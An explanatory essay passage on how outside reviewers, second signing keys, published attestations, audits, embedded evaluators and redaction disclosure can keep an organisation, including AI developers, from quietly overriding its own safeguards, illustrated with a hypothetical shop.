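| Embedded evaluator | A continuing view of how people and agents really work | Internal systems, discussions and staff | The company, if it can end the access or redact the findings |

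Even a veto binds only people who can't change the rule. If the shop made an outside specialist the required reviewer for refund code, Ruth and Daniel would need his approval, but Helen could have him removed the same afternoon. The shop's bank could deter this by writing the arrangement into its contract with the shop, so that dropping the reviewer without notice would breach it.

An outside signing key can constrain leadership only where users control the check. Tomas could give a second key to another maintainer, and the shop could set its own systems to refuse any version of his library without both signatures. Tomas then couldn't get a version into the shop on his own. A second key wouldn't protect the shop's website in the same way, because the site runs on Helen's servers and she can remove the check. The second keyholder also has to read the code or see convincing evidence that somebody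 else did, because signing whatever arrives adds no judgement.

Published attestations are the easiest to continue once a platform supports them. SLSA requires the platform to give the attestations for a version to anyone authorised to access that version. This works well for open-source software. Customers of a company with private code normally can't access it, although the company could publish the summaries without the code. Publishing an attestation makes it difficult to tamper with later, but the attestation could already be false when it is published.

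An audit's independence depends on the terms on which the auditor works. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with the power to elect directors to the company's board, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports. It had not done so when the August edition came out, according to The Next Web. Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits of AI developers from 2028. A developer can't cancel an audit that the law requires, but it could still influence the result if it chose the auditor or decided which systems counted as relevant. For code review, an auditor would need permission to examine individual merges and changes to the rules, since a written review policy reveals little about either.

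Evaluators who work inside a company could learn most, because they can ask engineers what they checked and watch what happens as a deadline approaches. They may also become reluctant to criticise people they see every day. Anthropic has announced new arrangements for independent evaluators. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues didn't include the access the company described, but they expect future terms to differ. Those terms should cover who can end the arrangement and what the evaluator may publish afterwards.

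An organisation can override most of these remedies, but they can prevent it from doing so unnoticed. For example, Anthropic can still remove a passage, but because METR has the right to disclose redactions, readers can learn that something is missing and whether it mattered.

The shop could get a modest version of this protection for little money. Each night, a script could send Nadia's firm the latest version ID of the default branch, the day's approvals and any edits to the rules. The firm would keep the files where nobody at the shop could delete them. Helen could order the script turned off, but Nadia would know by the next morning and could ask why.
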